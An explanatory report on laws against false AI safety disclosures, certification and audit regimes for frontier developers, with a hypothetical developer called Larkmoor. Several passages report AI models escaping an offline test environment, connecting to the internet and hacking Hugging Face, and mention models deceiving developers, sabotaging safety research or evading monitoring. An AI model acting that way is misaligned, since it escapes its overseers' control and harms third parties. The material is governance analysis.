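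The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, has the same two prohibitions and good-faith exception as SB 53. The amendment broadened the rule, which now covers statements outside the official documents and no longer requires New York to show that the developer knew a statement was false. It also narrowed the rule by removing the word "omissions". A statement can still be misleading because of what it leaves out, but the rule probably doesn't cover saying nothing at all on a subject.

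The amended act also cuts the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). As in California, the penalties apply only to large developers, and only the attorney general can bring a case. The act states that it creates no right for private parties to sue.

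New York went further than California in a few respects. A framework there must describe "in detail" how the company handles each risk, which should make compliance easier to judge. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners, and the office can fine them $1,000 for each day they leave false information in it uncorrected. But the amended act dropped the original's protection for employees, so whistleblowers there will have to rely on the state's general laws.

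Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's prohibitions and exception almost word for word. The fines match New York's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, and only the attorney general can enforce them. The Senate's version also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to help others verify claims about models.

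Illinois doesn't require developers to publish a framework or have an outsider audit their compliance with it until 1 January 2028, but its ban on false statements has no such delay. During 2027, Illinois could apparently fine a large developer for lying about its compliance with a framework that only California and New York required.

A single false sentence in L4's system card could break all three laws. If it were Larkmoor's first violation in each state, the three attorneys general could together seek up to $3 million.

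### The federal bill

Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, a bill with text dated 22 July 2026, would create a national version of these duties. It was still a proposal that autumn. At the end of September, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, mentioned a recent letter in which attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate large AI developers immediately.

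Section 4(e) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is both narrower and broader than the state rules. It covers only the transparency report a developer publishes with a model, so a false blog post would not violate it. The developer must also have acted "knowingly", which would excuse Larkmoor's careless error about the six evaluations. But the falsehood doesn't have to be material, and the clause bars conveying a "false impression" as well as making an inaccurate statement. The penalties apply to frontier developers of every size.

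The bill keeps the exception for statements that were reasonable and in good faith. This exception seems to add little, because a developer that knew its statement was inaccurate could rarely claim good faith. It might protect a company that described its safeguards vaguely to avoid helping attackers, although the bill separately lets companies redact such details.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day a violation continues counts as a new one. If Larkmoor knowingly published a false report on L4 and left it online for 90 days, the government could seek up to $90 million. Larkmoor would reply that section 4(e) prohibits *making* a false statement, which it did only once, on the day of publication. The bill's text leaves it unclear which reading is correct. The U.S. attorney general could sue for penalties and an injunction, as could any state attorney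 general who had opted in to receive developers' reports.

The bill has a stricter rule for the largest companies, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to tell the Commerce Department how they were responding to an outside assessor's recommendations. A material misrepresentation or omission in that report would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day, even if the company made it unknowingly and in good faith. A lie in the report could also be a crime under section 1001, since the report goes to a federal agency.

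### Answering questions from the European Commission

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model for the technical documentation the act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, list the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for misleading answers. A company's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for what they write. The act has no general ban on false public statements about a model's risks.

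Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" or doesn't answer the Commission's request for information. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission's power to impose these fines took effect on 2 August 2026.

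Article 99 covers answers to national authorities and to notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some high-risk AI products before sale. It would matter to Larkmoor if it built L4 into a medical device, for example. The maximum fine for a misleading answer is €7.5 million or 1 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though small companies pay at most the lower of the two.

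The main advantage of this approach is that it covers "incomplete" answers. The Commission could ask Larkmoor for every biological evaluation it had begun on L4, and an answer that left out the virologists' trial would be incomplete even if every sentence in it were true. The weakness is that the Commission has to know what to ask. It also has no duty to publish what it learns, so a good answer may do little for the public.

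The table sets out the rules together.

| Rule | Statements covered | State of mind | Defence | Maximum penalty | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Any statement about catastrophic risk or its management; for large developers, also compliance with their framework | None specified | Good faith and reasonable in the circumstances | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | State attorney general |
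| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | None specified | As in California | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one, for large developers only | State attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | As in California | None specified | As in California | As in New York | State attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act bill, section 4(e) | Required subjects in a transparency report | Knowledge | As in California | $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately | U.S. attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in |
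| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Answers to the Commission about general-purpose models | Intention or negligence | No separate exception | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Answers to national authorities and notified bodies | None specified, but intent and negligence affect the fine | No separate exception | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small companies) | National authorities |

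### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had classed as "high" risk for cybersecurity. Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had broken its own safety framework.

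Once a model reached the high risk level, OpenAI's framework called for safeguards to stop it from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

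The two sides also disagreed about the facts. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that its internal experts had confirmed this, but it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore couldn't rule it out, particularly since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

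Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

Under SB 53, falsely claiming to have followed a safety framework and failing to follow it are two different allegations. Even if OpenAI's claim to have complied was false, the company could be protected, provided its reading of the framework was honest and reasonable. Setting out that reading in the safety report helps its case, because readers could see which interpretation the company was using. The allegation that it failed to follow the framework is more dangerous for OpenAI, because the good-faith exception doesn't apply. A court would have to decide what the framework required, and both sides could use ambiguous wording to support their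 interpretations. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's requirement that protocols be specific enough for an outsider to judge compliance, so a company may find a loosely written framework easier to defend.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or court ruling on the complaint appears to have followed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can adopt any safety plan it likes and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

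### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's first major case against a frontier developer over catastrophic-risk concerns arose from an incident in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an offline environment, connected to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. OpenAI told CBS News that it had since strengthened its safeguards, notified affected organisations and published its findings (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

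Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the suit is based on claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large, and engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

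Those grounds come from laws much older than SB 53 and may be easier to use against misleading statements. Under California's unfair competition law, the state generally has to show that a business practice was likely to deceive the public, but it doesn't have to prove intent. The law has no exception matching the one in SB 53 and isn't limited to catastrophic risks. A court could therefore decide whether OpenAI misled the public without interpreting SB 53's rule on false statements.

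### Do these rules reward silence?

A company can't be fined for a false statement it never made, so lawyers may respond to these laws by cutting system cards down to the minimum. The public could then learn less than it did when disclosure was voluntary.

However, the most important reports are compulsory. A large developer in California has to publish the results of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, and it can be fined as much for leaving them out as for lying about them. The good-faith exception also lets Larkmoor publish an uncertain judgement about L4 without fearing a fine if the judgement turns out to be wrong. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, published five months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic still admitted that it was uncertain how much the model might help experts. But Anthropic is only one company, and it supported the law. A better test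 would compare many developers' system cards from before and after January 2026.

The reply works less well for information beyond the minimum. SB 53 requires summaries, and developers are "encouraged, but not required" to disclose more. Each additional detail is another chance to be wrong, and the law does not reward developers for including it. The duty to report results also depends on the company's own framework. If Larkmoor removed the virologists' trial from its framework before running it, SB 53 would not specifically require a summary of the result. Larkmoor would have to publish and justify the change if it was material. It might mislead readers if it then described its biological testing as complete, but it could avoid that by saying less about the testing.

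Developers can also redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. In California, the full version stays with the company unless an investigator obtains it. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require developers to send an unredacted copy to the Commerce Department, where officials could check whether the redactions changed the report's meaning.

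For smaller frontier developers the objection is mostly right. They don't have to publish anything about catastrophic risk, and if they choose to, they take on a duty to be accurate. SB 53 doesn't fine them for breaching that duty, so it deters them less from publishing, but the public also has less reason to trust what they publish.

Even compulsory incident reporting does not cover every incident. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A breakout that injures nobody may still count if the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might therefore not have to be reported. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require developers to report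 any loss of control, whether or not it injured anyone.

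## What does a certificate certify?

When an outside body certifies an AI developer, it vouches for a claim about that company. Most of the large AI companies now hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages its AI work. The certificate contains no finding about whether a particular model is dangerous. An outside body could in principle certify a model too, but nobody has yet built the system of standards and assessors this would require.

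### From the standard to the certificate

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. To get a certificate, Larkmoor would have to pay a private certification body to audit it.

Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Britain has UKAS, and the United States has several, including the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* explains that they assess a certifier's competence, consistency and impartiality against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers. Under ANAB's *MS Accreditation Manual* (2022), an accreditation lasts up to five years. At least once a year, ANAB assesses the certifier's office and watches the certifier audit a client.

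Larkmoor's first audit would have two stages. In the first, the auditors would read its policies and other documents to see whether it was ready. In the second, they would look for evidence that staff did what the documents required. They would record any departure from the standard as a "nonconformity", and Larkmoor would have to correct any major ones before receiving a certificate. Someone at the certifier who had not taken part in the audit would make the final decision on whether to grant it.

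A certificate lasts three years. According to slides from IAS (2021), another American accreditation body, shorter "surveillance" audits take place in the first and second years, and a recertification audit in the third. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, obtained its certificate in November 2024 and reported that its first surveillance audit a year later produced no findings.

The certifier can also suspend a certificate. NQA Malaysia's *Certification Process*, a certifier's guide for clients, allows this when a company seriously or persistently fails to meet the standard, which can include responding inadequately to nonconformities. If the company doesn't fix the problem, usually within six months, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. Larkmoor would then have to stop advertising the certificate, but it could go on training and selling models because ISO/IEC 42001 is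 voluntary.

### Products, processes and organisations

A certificate for a product, such as a smoke alarm, means that a certifier has found that this type of alarm meets set requirements, usually after testing samples. A certificate can also cover a process, such as a method of farming, or an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and internal checks. For Larkmoor, the three might read:

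- **Product:** "L4, in the version released on 1 June and with its filters on, gave novices no more help than a search engine in Trial Y."
- **Process:** "Larkmoor's biological-risk testing of L4 met Standard X."
- **Organisation:** "Larkmoor has an AI management system that meets ISO/IEC 42001."

Only the product certificate contains a finding about L4 itself.

Google's certificate for ISO 9001, a standard for quality management, is similarly narrow, though the phrase "ISO 9001 certified" doesn't show it. The certificate, which EY CertifyPoint (2026) re-issued in July 2026, covers only software development, deployment and customer support for business customers of Google Cloud Platform and Google Workspace. Because the auditors looked only at samples, EY CertifyPoint disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization being certified". It also forbids Google from using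 the certificate to label products or services.

### What the auditors of an AI management system check

ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, defines an AI management system as the connected parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives for providing, developing or using AI, together with the processes for achieving them (ISO, 2025). In practice, a company has to assign responsibility for AI risks, assess them, document its decisions, monitor the results and respond to problems.

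An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls. Their subjects include data, the effects of AI systems on people, the stages of a system's life, and relations with suppliers and customers, according to 365agents' *ISO/IEC 42001*, a guide from a company that sells AI voice agents. A company decides which controls apply to it and must justify leaving any out. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

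Auditors can't examine every decision at a large company, so they take samples. At Larkmoor, they might pick L4 and two smaller products and ask for the risk assessment of each. They could check that an authorised person had approved each release beforehand, then interview engineers to see whether the written procedure matched what happened. A missing assessment for L4 would be a nonconformity. But if Larkmoor had completed the assessment and judged the biological risk acceptable, the auditors would not normally repeat the experiments behind that judgment.

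The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 from ISO (2025) bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also bars them from carrying out a client's internal audits, even under another name. Without these rules, a certifier could audit its own work.

The draft also requires audit teams to know the client's field of AI and how the client uses it, though team members can supply that knowledge between them. Its examples include natural language processing and data mining for fields, and healthcare and retail for uses. A team could meet this requirement for an ordinary software company without knowing anything about virology, but it would need someone who knows virology to audit Larkmoor's biological testing well.

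Certifiers calculate the length of an audit partly from the number of people who work on the client's AI systems. They can adjust the figure for other factors, but headcount is a poor guide to danger because a small team can build a very capable model.

### Which developers hold the certificate

In August 2026 CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, named AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The certificates cover different things:

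- **Anthropic** received its certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, a certifier that ANAB accredits. Anthropic (2025) announced it as a certificate for the company's AI management system, without listing the models or products in scope.
- **Google** announced its certificate in December 2024, as Manfra (2024), in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, reported. It covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app.
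- **Microsoft** has certification for a catalogue of models on its Azure cloud service and for Security Copilot, according to Microsoft. It also has a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat.
- **AWS** began with four services, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use models from several developers.
- **IBM** has a certificate for the management system behind its Granite models.

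It is harder to tell whether OpenAI holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. StackPosture's *OpenAI*, an unsigned page that tracks software companies' credentials, recorded one on OpenAI's trust portal on 10 June 2026. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated that July, does not list the standard. The omission proves little, because the page also leaves out two other ISO standards that OpenAI advertises elsewhere. Neither page gives the certificate's scope.

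Companies can also use the standard without a certificate. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) refers to ISO/IEC 42001 alongside other guidance on managing risk. xAI is describing its own practices there, and no auditor has to confirm the description.

Most of the published scopes are limited to products for customers. Some of the worst risks from frontier models could arise while a company is still training or testing them. A certificate for a chatbot service might not cover that work, so a reader needs the scope statement as well as the company's announcement.

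### How a certified company can release a dangerous model

Suppose Larkmoor finds that L4 helps trained virologists a great deal. It records the risk and rates it acceptable because its filters block most dangerous requests. It makes a manager responsible for the risk, obtains the required signature and releases the model. Four months later the auditors find every document in order. They could object if Larkmoor had ignored its criteria for accepting risks, but Larkmoor wrote those criteria, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how much a model may help someone make a biological weapon.

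If StackPosture's record is right, OpenAI held a certificate weeks before its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack alone doesn't show that the certificate was wrong. The certificate's scope may have excluded internal testing, and a management system can meet ISO/IEC 42001 and still fail to prevent an accident. OpenAI had classed GPT-6 Astra as a critical cybersecurity risk but began to release it in September, with restrictions on the most dangerous capabilities. The standard doesn't forbid such a release if the company assesses and handles the risk through its own process.

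The certificate still has some value. A company with no risk assessments, or with nobody responsible for them, should fail the audit. In its announcement, Anthropic calls the certificate "independent validation" of a framework for managing risks, which is fair. Anthropic also lists rigorous testing "to verify systems behave as intended" as one element of the framework. An auditor can confirm that Anthropic does this testing without establishing that Claude, its model, behaves as intended.

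### A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion

AI companies often advertise SOC 2 alongside their ISO certificates. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms and policies, quotes an OpenAI page describing its API as "audited and certified for SOC 2 Type 2 compliance". But a SOC 2 audit produces a report, not a certificate. The report contains an accountant's opinion on a company's controls.

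The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes the criteria for SOC 2. A licensed accounting firm carries out the audit, and other accountants review the quality of that firm's audits, as State of AI's *Your AI Vendor Is Issuing Its Own SOC 2* (2026) explains. The criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether a system processes data completely and accurately). Security is compulsory, and companies choose which of the other categories to include.

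A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. OpenAI's latest Type 2 report covers July 2025 to June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, so it ends just before the attack on Hugging Face. It includes four of the five categories, omitting processing integrity. None of the five covers whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

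SOC 2 reports give "reasonable assurance", which is a high but not absolute level of confidence. If Larkmoor had asked accountants for this assurance on its claim to have run all six biological evaluations, they would have compared the claim with the original test records and questioned the testers. They could then have stated that, in their opinion, the claim was correct in all material respects. "Limited assurance" requires less work, mainly asking questions and looking for inconsistencies. The accountants could then have reported only that nothing had come to their attention to suggest the claim was materially wrong.

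The weaker wording can reassure readers who don't know how little work may support it. Google's ISO 9001 certificate mentions a separate "AT-210" report by an EY accounting firm on the same subject. "AT-210" appears to refer to the American standard for review engagements, which give only limited assurance.

In a reasonable-assurance engagement, accountants can reach four kinds of opinion:

| Opinion | Meaning | What might lead to it at Larkmoor |
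|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The claim is correct in all material respects | The records show six completed evaluations |
| Qualified | The claim is correct except for a stated problem | Five evaluations are complete, but the virologists' trial is not |
| Adverse | The problems are so widespread that the claim as a whole is wrong | Larkmoor completed only one evaluation |
| Disclaimer | The accountants lacked the evidence to reach an opinion | Larkmoor would not show them the original results |

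A "qualified" opinion means the auditor has reservations, although the word suggests competence. Larkmoor could receive one and still truthfully announce that it had a SOC 2 report. A customer has to read the opinion and the exceptions, which usually requires the company's permission. A certificate is easier to check, because the certifier either issues it or doesn't, but it rarely includes what the auditors found wrong.

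### When Europe requires an outside assessor

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for "high-risk" AI systems before they go on the market. These include many systems for recruitment, education and credit scoring, along with AI in some regulated products. The EU has postponed some of the main requirements for these systems until 2027 and 2028, as CEPA notes.

Under Article 43 of the act, most providers will assess themselves. If Larkmoor built a recruitment tool on L4, it would check its own quality management system, technical documentation and design process against the act, and no outside body would have to approve the result.

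Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, can assess themselves only if they have fully applied recognised European standards or official specifications that cover the requirements. Otherwise a notified body, which is an organisation that a national government designates, must examine the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority does this instead.

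The rules for products such as medical devices apply to the AI in them. If a device built on L4 already needed a notified body's approval, that body would also check it against the AI Act's requirements.

In July 2026 Europe's standards organisations published the first standard meant to help companies comply with the act. It covers quality management at providers of high-risk systems. Once the European Commission formally recognises the standard, a company that follows it will be legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give a company that presumption, CEPA explains, because the ISO standard covers general AI management rather than the act's specific obligations.

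Whichever route applies, the provider finally signs an EU declaration of conformity. Article 47 makes the provider responsible for the system's compliance, and the declaration must state that the provider issues it under its sole responsibility. The declaration is therefore a first-party statement, even when it cites a notified body's certificate. The provider also applies the CE mark. For the recruitment tool, the declaration and the mark would rest on Larkmoor's own assessment.

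The act doesn't require a conformity assessment for L4 on its own, because general-purpose models have separate rules. A notified body might therefore examine a face-recognition product built on L4 without anyone having certified L4 itself for biological risk.

### The certificate behind the PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. It filled many of the implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. From 1997 the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, as PIP's notified body, assessed its quality system, which allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

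TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It did not test the implants or look at PIP's business records, which might have shown what silicone the company was buying. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the auditors. PIP had prepared what the auditors saw, so its system could look sound to them.

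PIP went into liquidation, and in 2013 a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud. PIP could not compensate its customers, so many women sued the certifier.

One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland in Germany. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that the law did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once they had evidence that a device might not comply. National law largely determined whether they were liable to patients for failing to do so. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year. In France, however, the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

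TÜV Rheinland kept its business and later became a notified body under stricter EU rules for medical devices. Those rules require unannounced audits of manufacturers at least once every five years.

For an ordinary ISO certificate, the accreditation body could suspend or withdraw a negligent certifier's accreditation, and clients could sue for breach of contract. ISO/IEC 42006's final draft also requires certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to the revenue of the companies they certify. But this cover is for damage from organisational failures to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 and, according to a note, "is not product liability". If L4 helped someone carry out an attack, the victims might find it very hard to recover anything from Larkmoor's certifier.

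### What a certificate for a frontier model would need

State of AI argues that established forms of assurance have outside rules, an outside assessor, someone who checks that assessor, and a document for the customer. When OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as a critical cyber risk, it had written the framework, set the threshold and run the evaluations itself. The US government reviewed the model before release, but customers received no independent report on the classification.

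State of AI also reports that no body accredits assessors of AI capabilities, though some recent American laws and bills provide for governments to recognise or license outside assessors. Against those who think certification is premature, it argues that SOC 2 had no criteria either until someone wrote them. That is true, but accountants could already check whether a company had revoked a former employee's password. Nobody has an equally dependable way to find the most harmful thing a model can do.

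A certificate for L4 would therefore need an agreed test, with a threshold and criteria for judging the result. It would also have to state how hard the testers had tried to draw out dangerous abilities. An assessor could certify a finding such as "Ten virologists with full access for six weeks did not exceed threshold Z", but not the claim "L4 is safe".

The assessors would need access to the model without its filters, and secure facilities to keep dangerous results from leaking. State of AI points out that confidentiality agreements already allow outsiders to inspect sensitive work at defence and pharmaceutical companies. Some of the assessors' visits should be unannounced, given what happened at PIP.

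The certificate would also have to identify the exact version of L4, its filters and the tools it could use. A three-year term makes little sense for a product that Larkmoor might change next week. The AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". A model certificate could have a similar rule, with a list of the changes that would invalidate the certificate.

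Finally, someone would need the power to act when a certificate proved wrong. Larkmoor could switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. If Larkmoor had published L4's weights, the certifier could withdraw the certificate, but nobody could recall the copies of the model.

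## What will auditors have to sign under the new audit laws?

Laws can require an outside auditor to assess whether a frontier developer followed its own safety framework, and whether that framework is good enough to control the risk. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year to assess whether they followed their frameworks. California has passed laws about who may audit AI companies, but it doesn't require an audit. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require both assessments for the largest companies.

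The two answers can differ. Suppose Larkmoor removes the trial with trained virologists from its framework, then runs the five remaining evaluations and finds no result above its threshold. An auditor checking compliance would have to report that Larkmoor followed its framework, but one checking adequacy could object that Larkmoor never found out how much L4 helps the people best able to misuse it.

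### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, requires the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the findings.

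The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its obligations;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including the authority it gives to the senior staff responsible;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, and any conflicts of interest they have;
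- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, "certifying the results of the audit".

The lead auditor signs by name but not under oath. The word "substantially" gives her some discretion. If Larkmoor had completed five of the six evaluations that its framework required, she might conclude that it had substantially complied and list the missing one as a material deviation. Larkmoor could then quote the finding of substantial compliance in a press release without mentioning the deviation listed in the full report. The amendment also doesn't specify whether she must give reasonable assurance or only limited assurance, which is weaker.

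The scope of the audit is less clear. Under the May amendment, the auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section". Those include the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so she might have to review Larkmoor's blog posts as well as its testing. But Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, summarises the signed law as requiring an audit against the developer's framework. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes the audit in the same way. On either reading, the auditor's recommendations are about complying with the rules, not whether Larkmoor's thresholds are sensible.

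The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. Larkmoor can make her read this material on its premises and forbid her to take notes or copies. Within 30 days of receiving her report, Larkmoor must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Under the amendment, officials who ask for the report also get the redacted copy. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who knows the full findings, unless an investigation forces Larkmoor to disclose them.

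A large developer that skips the audit faces the act's usual fines, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### Who could do the work?

James and Chase Malackowski, who founded the AI assurance company AIQA Global, argue in The Korea Times that the Illinois statute "describes a profession that does not exist". They note that it sets up no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors. An auditor who signs a false report therefore has no AI auditing licence to lose, although ordinary law on fraud or negligence might still apply.

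The Malackowskis see two main groups of candidate auditors. Large accounting firms know how to audit a company against a stated framework but would have to add expertise in frontier models. Specialist evaluators have that expertise, but they test models rather than audit companies' compliance. Many of them also have research relationships with the developers, and the Malackowskis say the act forbids these. That reading seems too strong, since the act bars financial interests, and an evaluator with free access to a model for research may not have one.

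The gap is real, though the authors sell the kind of service they say is missing. They expect it to close, as similar gaps have before. In 1894, when electrical faults were burning down buildings and manufacturers were insisting that their products were safe, an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical equipment. It became Underwriters Laboratories, which now tests many kinds of products.

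### California regulates the auditors first

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026. CBS News quoted Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, as a legal guide on Mondaq explains, although the CBS News article is headlined *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

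From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether Larkmoor follows the framework that SB 53 requires would probably count, but a private test of L4's knowledge of virology might not.

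The act has three main rules on independence. An auditor can't take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also can't evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit in the past 12 months. If Larkmoor's head of testing joined an audit firm, she would have to wait a year before auditing the tests she used to run.

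The auditor's report must cover the scope, results and limitations of the audit, how to fix any deficiencies, and whether the client followed its internal safety standards. It must also include a signed and dated compliance statement. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years. If the agency confirms a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants in good standing count as meeting some of these requirements, and the state's accountancy board coordinates enforcement against them.

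SB 813 adds a voluntary tier in which auditors that demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risk can apply for recognition as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Recognised IVOs must report every year on their methods, their governance and any funding relevant to their independence.

Developers have a legal reason to hire them. If someone sues Larkmoor over harm that L4 caused, the fact that it had an audit under SB 813 "is relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. According to the guide on Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt Larkmoor. If the IVO had warned that L4 was helping virologists and Larkmoor released it anyway, the victim's lawyers would want to show the jury that warning.

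SB 813 also requires the agency to limit duplicate work. A developer can reuse earlier audits, such as those for ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2, after an analysis of the gaps between them and the new requirements. For a claim about L4's biological risk, those gaps would be very large.

### Newsom's order and the November report

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which moved up some of their deadlines by about a year. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order followed the attack on Hugging Face and other security incidents involving AI.

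Newsom also asked for advice on going further. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, the ideas under consideration included placing an IVO inside each frontier developer's labs to carry out regular audits, and verifying, to an IVO's standards, the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file under state law.

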